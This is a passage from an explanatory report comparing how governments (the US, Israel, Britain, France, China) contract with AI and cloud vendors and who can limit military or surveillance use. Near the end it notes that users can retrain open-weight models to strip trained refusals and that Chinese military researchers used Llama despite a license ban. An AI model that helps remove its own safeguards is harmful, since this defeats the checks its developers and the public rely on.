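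Definitions are a harder problem, especially for weapons. Since the 1980s the US Navy has had Phalanx guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react. A law requiring a person to authorize every lethal shot could prohibit such a gun if it might hit a crewed aircraft. Legislators would have to write an exception for defensive systems, which would give the Pentagon a reason to call more of its systems defensive. Legislators would also have to decide how specific an authorization must be, which Directive 3000.09 leaves open for a drone swarm pursuing scattered tanks.

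Congress has regulated classified work in a public law before, despite the further objection that it cannot sensibly do so. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set public rules for secret wiretaps and created a court to approve them. But after September 2001 the National Security Agency collected some Americans' communications without that court's approval, and the public learned of it only in December 2005. People who suspect secret surveillance also have difficulty suing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists lacked standing to sue because they could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

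A prohibition on classified uses therefore needs someone with access who can report a violation. Congress could require an inspector general to examine how agencies use AI on Americans' data. It could also protect cleared vendor employees, such as OpenAI's engineers at military commands, when they report misuse to the intelligence committees.

A firm statutory ban seems better suited to surveillance than to weapons, because the gap in surveillance law is fairly easy to describe and closing it would mainly inconvenience investigators. For weapons, Congress might do better to set procedures than to list forbidden systems. It could require testing and a legal review that no official may waive, and require the Pentagon to notify the committees before it fields an autonomous weapon. These requirements would be weaker than Anthropic's red line, but they would also apply to any company that replaced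 Anthropic.

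## Military AI suppliers in Israel, Britain, France and China

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit over suspected mass surveillance. Google and Amazon had reportedly given up the right to do this in Israel years earlier. No vendor is known to have cut off the Pentagon in this way. Britain, France and China also buy AI from private companies, but any disputes with their suppliers have stayed almost entirely out of public view.

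### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Israel's Ministry of Defense bought software, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation under Microsoft's standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024, during the war in Gaza, was nearly 200 times higher than just before the October 2023 Hamas attack.

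In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company also acknowledged a large gap in this review, because it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

On August 6, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft opened another review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants.

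Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review relied on the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The investigators never opened the unit's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. Business records can still show how much storage a customer uses, where it is and which AI services the customer runs, because a cloud provider needs this information for billing. They can also show what the customer wants to build, because the provider's engineers and sales staff discuss it.

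Suppose the bills show that an intelligence unit keeps a huge archive in one data center and pays for speech transcription and translation. The unit could be intercepting phone calls on a mass scale, or it could have recorded a smaller set of targets over many years. Emails describing the project might settle the question. Otherwise, only the recordings would show whose calls they were.

Microsoft found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* reported that the company had determined its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, a firmer conclusion than Smith's wording supports. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, says the company gave the ministry a chance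 to show that its use had complied with the terms, but does not mention any answer.

Microsoft therefore acted on strong suspicion and left the customer to rebut it. This seems a reasonable standard for a vendor that refuses to read customers' data, although it is hard on a customer that has an innocent explanation but must keep it secret. A commercial vendor can also act on less evidence than a court would need, because it is only deciding whom to supply.

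Microsoft had much more power here than Anthropic had over Claude Gov because it ran the servers. It could end particular subscriptions without affecting the rest of the ministry's account, and it kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel. But Microsoft could not see what the unit was doing just by running the servers. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which was based partly on sources outside the company who had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from seeing.

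IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that outside journalism and the legal review that followed triggered Microsoft's action, rather than criticism from staff. The journalists supplied the evidence, but Microsoft had begun its earlier review partly because of employees' concerns. Staff protests also continued through the summer and probably made the new allegations harder to ignore.

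### What the unit did next

The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's final report also mentions press accounts of a planned move to a competing platform, but doesn't name the platform. Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after the article, so the unit had probably already moved the data by then.

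Other military units seem to have followed. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported estimates that defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. Microsoft enforced its limit, but the limit no longer protected anyone once the customer left. If the surveillance was as The Guardian described, it may well have continued on another company's servers.

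Microsoft lost some business over its refusal, but Israel did not try to ruin the company in response. According to Globes, both sides wanted to renew the ministry's contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale. The ministry still depends on Windows and Office, which are harder to replace than storage. Israel also has far less power over an American company than Washington does, and an Israeli ban would have put only a small part of Microsoft's revenue at risk.

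Investigators from Microsoft's headquarters traveled to Israel to look into claims that local managers had not been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, then left, along with several managers in its governance department, and headquarters put the subsidiary under Microsoft France. Microsoft has not publicly linked Haimovich's departure to the investigation. EFF welcomed the departure as a sign that people could lose their jobs for breaking the company's human rights commitments, but complained that Microsoft had not fully disclosed its findings or specified which services it had suspended.

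Microsoft published its final report in June 2026. The report's new procedures include closer review of national security contracts before signing, further checks when a project or conflict changes, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder pointed out that the report leaves out the staff departures and that nobody ever examined the contents of the military data.

Microsoft also said it would review how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. It did not explain why, but one possible reason is that an engineer with an Israeli clearance may know what a unit is building and be legally barred from telling headquarters. The employees who know most about a breach would then be committing a crime if they reported it, even through an anonymous channel. OpenAI could face the same problem with its cleared engineers at American commands.

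European privacy law gave Microsoft another reason to act, because it could apply to the data stored on servers in the Netherlands. IHRB describes this as a material risk that alarmed the company. Shareholders put less pressure on Microsoft. In December 2025 they rejected a proposal that it assess how well its human rights checks work, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use*.

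### What Google and Amazon reportedly gave up

Israel bought its main government cloud through Project Nimbus, which Google and Amazon won in 2021. The contract covers the whole government, including the military.

The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) describes a 63-page overview of the contract that Israel published on its procurement site. Israel adjusted both suppliers' service agreements, and the adjusted versions are "the only terms that shall apply". The government "may make any use of any service" in a supplier's catalog. A related document about the marketplace for other companies' software bars restrictions of any kind, including "permitted use" rules.

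Google has repeatedly said that ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. That could be partly true if the adjusted terms kept some of Google's wording, but Israel's finance ministry says those terms are confidential, and Google would not discuss them.

In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published an investigation based on leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to the version republished by The Wire, Google and Amazon are not allowed to restrict how Israel uses their products, even when the use breaches their terms of service. If this is accurate, neither company could do what Microsoft did without breaking its contract. The reported ban also seems to apply whether or not the use is lawful, so it would give the customer more freedom than Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause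 does.

The leaked documents also describe what Android Authority calls a "winking mechanism" for alerting Israel when a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to disclose the order. Under Nimbus, the company would reportedly send Israel a small payment whose amount matches the dialing code of the country involved. Google and Amazon denied legal wrongdoing. They also agreed to build data centers in Israel, which keeps government data further from foreign regulators than the data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands.

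In December 2020, before Google signed the Project Nimbus contract with Israel, Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that the contract would be "non negotiable", that Israel could change it unilaterally, and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) adds that a confidential internal report had raised the same concern about control. Google's 2018 AI principles, which ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, were still in force when it signed, but the company would have had great difficulty enforcing them under the contract.

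Israel had a sound reason for some of these terms. A government that moves its hospital, tax and pension systems to foreign companies' servers needs assurance that a boycott campaign in California cannot shut them down. But the terms, as reported, give a surveillance archive the same protection as a hospital. Israel could have protected those public services and still let a supplier end a particular use after an independent review.

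Lawfare argued after the Microsoft decision that vendors' "kill switches" give them a new practical ability to regulate state surveillance. The Nimbus contract suggests that a government can remove most of this ability if it writes the contract before it depends on the supplier. Israel set the terms in the tender, when it had two bidders that badly wanted the work. The Pentagon signed with Anthropic and later tried to change the terms, which made the dispute much harder to avoid.

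EFF wrote in April 2026 that neither Google nor Amazon had taken meaningful action over Nimbus. EFF said Amazon had ignored its letters and Google had promised answers for more than a year and a half without giving any. EFF argues that both companies could follow Microsoft's example, but that argument is weaker if they did sign these contract terms. They could still break the contract and pay for it, or decline to bid for the next one, but they would have given up in 2021 the cheaper option of following Microsoft without a breach.

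### Britain's rules on dependable AI

The limits Britain's Ministry of Defence sets on AI apply mainly to the ministry itself. In November 2024 it published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive for everyone in the ministry who develops, buys or uses AI. The directive puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and a project's ethical risk affects how senior its approver must be.

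If an army team wanted a language model to sort intelligence reports and suggest which vehicles to watch, the directive would require the team to assess the risks, test the model for the job, make sure users understand its weaknesses and keep monitoring it in service. The supplier would have to provide evidence for much of this. The directive therefore gives the ministry a reason to ask how a model fails, whereas Hegseth's January strategy mostly encourages program managers to field models quickly.

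The directive is still internal policy, which ministers can change without a vote in Parliament. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets, which is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". A House of Lords committee asked the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but it declined.

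Most of Britain's publicized agreements with the leading AI developers are not military contracts. The government's technology department signed non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The government named defense and security among the areas where it hoped to use OpenAI's technology, but such a memorandum does not determine what soldiers may use a model for.

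The Ministry of Defence has made larger commitments to companies that supply infrastructure and software. In September 2025 it announced a £400 million contract with Google for a cloud that runs on isolated servers in Britain, and a partnership with Palantir, whose software can run several developers' models. The vendors would probably see little of what users do, as on American classified networks.

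Britain has no published general rule on whether a vendor's usage policy binds its military, so the answer depends on each contract. The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI neither requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" nor gives them a right to restrict use. Under G-Cloud, a common route for buying cloud services across the British government, the supplier's own terms can form part of the contract, but the government's terms prevail if the two conflict. A usage policy could therefore apply where the government's terms don't address the same point. The ministry negotiates its largest contracts separately and does not publish their full text.

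British law also restricts some of the uses that Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict. The intelligence agencies generally need a warrant to keep and examine large sets of personal data about people who are mostly of no interest to them, and a judicial commissioner has to approve the warrant if the data is sensitive. Inspectors from the same oversight body can look at classified records. These safeguards do not prevent every abuse, and Parliament loosened the rules in 2024 for data in which people have little expectation of privacy. But someone outside the chain of command can see what the agencies are doing, which neither OpenAI's published terms nor Anthropic's old usage policy made possible.

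Britain could also exclude a supplier, since under the Procurement Act 2023 a minister can put a company on a debarment list for national security reasons. The minister must notify the company, which then has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the listing before it takes effect. Anthropic had no such chance before Hegseth excluded it. A British minister who wanted to punish a company for its usage policy would therefore find it harder to exclude the company before justifying the decision.

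### France and its national supplier

In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry concluded a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops language models. The agreement makes Mistral's models, software and services available to all of the armed forces and to some public research bodies under the ministry, including the atomic energy commission. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement. The systems run on French-controlled infrastructure, which the ministry presented as a matter of sovereignty.

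A national supplier protects an army from losing access to AI because of a foreign decision. If the French army depended on an American model, officials in Washington could interrupt the supply. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made that risk concrete. The American vendor's executives could also cut off access if they disliked a French operation. Mistral, by contrast, is subject to French law, and the state's investment bank, Bpifrance, owns a stake in it.

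Buying from a French company does not clearly remove the conflict between a vendor's limits and a ministry's wishes. Mistral does not appear to have published red lines like Anthropic's, and it sought defense work early. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones. Mistral and the French ministry may therefore have had nothing to disagree about. Mistral also markets itself as Europe's sovereign alternative, which would make it awkward to refuse the French army.

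Mistral has released several open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 license, which does not restrict military use, so France can use them without an agreement. The ministry's agreement with Mistral adds access to the company's commercial models and to engineers who can adapt them to military data. If the engineers objected to a project, they could stop helping, but the ministry would keep whatever it had already installed.

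In 2019 the French armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said that France would not hand decisions over life and death to a machine. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee, whose opinions are not binding, advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted systems with some autonomy under human command. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

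A 2023 military planning law also lets the French government require companies to put defense orders ahead of civilian ones, a power that resembles the US Defense Production Act. The government has had no obvious reason to use it against Mistral.

Buying from a domestic supplier therefore removes a foreign veto and makes any domestic disagreement harder to see. The ministry has not published the agreement's terms on use, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral asked for limits, whether officials refused them, or whether neither side raised the subject. France would also have trouble finding another French developer of similar size to replace Mistral. In principle this gives the company leverage like Anthropic's in early 2026, but the French state is its customer, regulator and part owner.

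### China's suppliers and the limits of the evidence

Under a national policy called "military-civil fusion", the Chinese Communist Party promotes cooperation between civilian technology companies and the military. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. The 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilization. Neither law mentions AI models or usage policies, and public examples of officials invoking them against an AI developer are hard to find. But a company that received such a demand could not challenge it in an independent court, and newspapers probably would not report it.

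Procurement records provide firmer evidence. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and identified 1,560 winning organizations. State-owned arms makers won many of the contracts, as did younger private companies and universities. The notices show that the military buys AI widely and that suppliers compete for the work. The researchers could not see classified contracts, and the notices seldom show whether anyone used the product in an operation.

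It is easy to overstate the evidence on DeepSeek, China's best-known model developer. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that military procurement records mentioned it more than 150 times. Reuters later found about a dozen military tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek's models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco promoted a combat support vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek, and Chinese press reports described military hospitals using the company's models to suggest treatments.

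These records show that the military wants DeepSeek's models and uses at least some of them, but not that DeepSeek sold the military anything. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a contractor can put one on a military network and advertise the result without telling the company. The American official may have had evidence of direct help, but did not release any.

The license for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later the company released R1 under the MIT license, which has no such restriction. The likely explanation is commercial, because developers prefer simple licenses, and no public evidence suggests that the government asked for the change. The limit had little practical force anyway. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a model from the American company Meta,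 even though its license also banned military use. Meta called the use unauthorized but could do nothing to stop it.

Trained refusals are not much of an obstacle either, because users can retrain an open-weight model to remove them. R1 already answered more of EdgeRunner's military questions than any other public model. China's rules for public chatbots require companies to control politically sensitive answers. Those rules do not apply to models that an institution develops and uses without offering them to the public, so the military can use models without such controls.

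Chinese companies have sometimes set limits on military use. In April 2022 the drone maker DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine so that neither side would use its products in combat. Later that year Unitree, which makes robot dogs, signed a pledge with Boston Dynamics and other companies not to put weapons on general-purpose robots. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. If that is true, the army may have obtained the robot through a reseller.

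Both companies could make these promises in public, but DJI's suspension affected foreign armies. No leading Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have refused a contract with China's military over how it would use a model. Some may have declined quietly, or avoided bidding because they feared American sanctions. The usual conclusion that they cannot refuse fits China's laws and political system well. It remains an inference, because neither a refusal that officials tolerated nor one they punished privately would leave a public record.

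### Who sets the limits, who sees a breach and what refusal costs

| Case | Who sets limits on use | Who could notice a breach | Known cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in Israel | Microsoft, through its standard terms | The military, journalists' sources and, partly, Microsoft | Lost cloud business |
| Google and Amazon in Israel | Mainly the Israeli government, if the reports are right | The military; perhaps the companies in part | Breach of contract |
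| Britain | The ministry and Parliament; perhaps vendors in some contracts | The ministry, plus independent inspectors for some surveillance | No public case |
| France | The ministry | The ministry | No public case |
| China | The party and the military | The military and its contractors | No public case |

The American dispute is unusual mostly because so much of it happened in public. A military can get much the same freedom without an ultimatum if it writes its terms into a tender, as Israel reportedly did, or buys from a company that never set limits on how its products could be used. The absence of similar disputes in Britain and France is therefore weak evidence that vendors there have kept their limits.

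It also matters whether the customer is the vendor's own government. Microsoft could lose most of its Israeli military work with little effect on its finances. Anthropic faced a government that could cut it off from customers across the American economy, and a Chinese developer needs Beijing's permission to operate. Vendors are probably freest to enforce their limits abroad, where they also tend to understand the customer's laws and operations least.

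For Britain and other countries that buy American models, domestic inspection is more valuable than a vendor's promise. An American vendor may be willing to cut off a foreign ministry, but Microsoft learned where to look from a newspaper report, whereas an inspector with a security clearance could have asked to hear the recordings.
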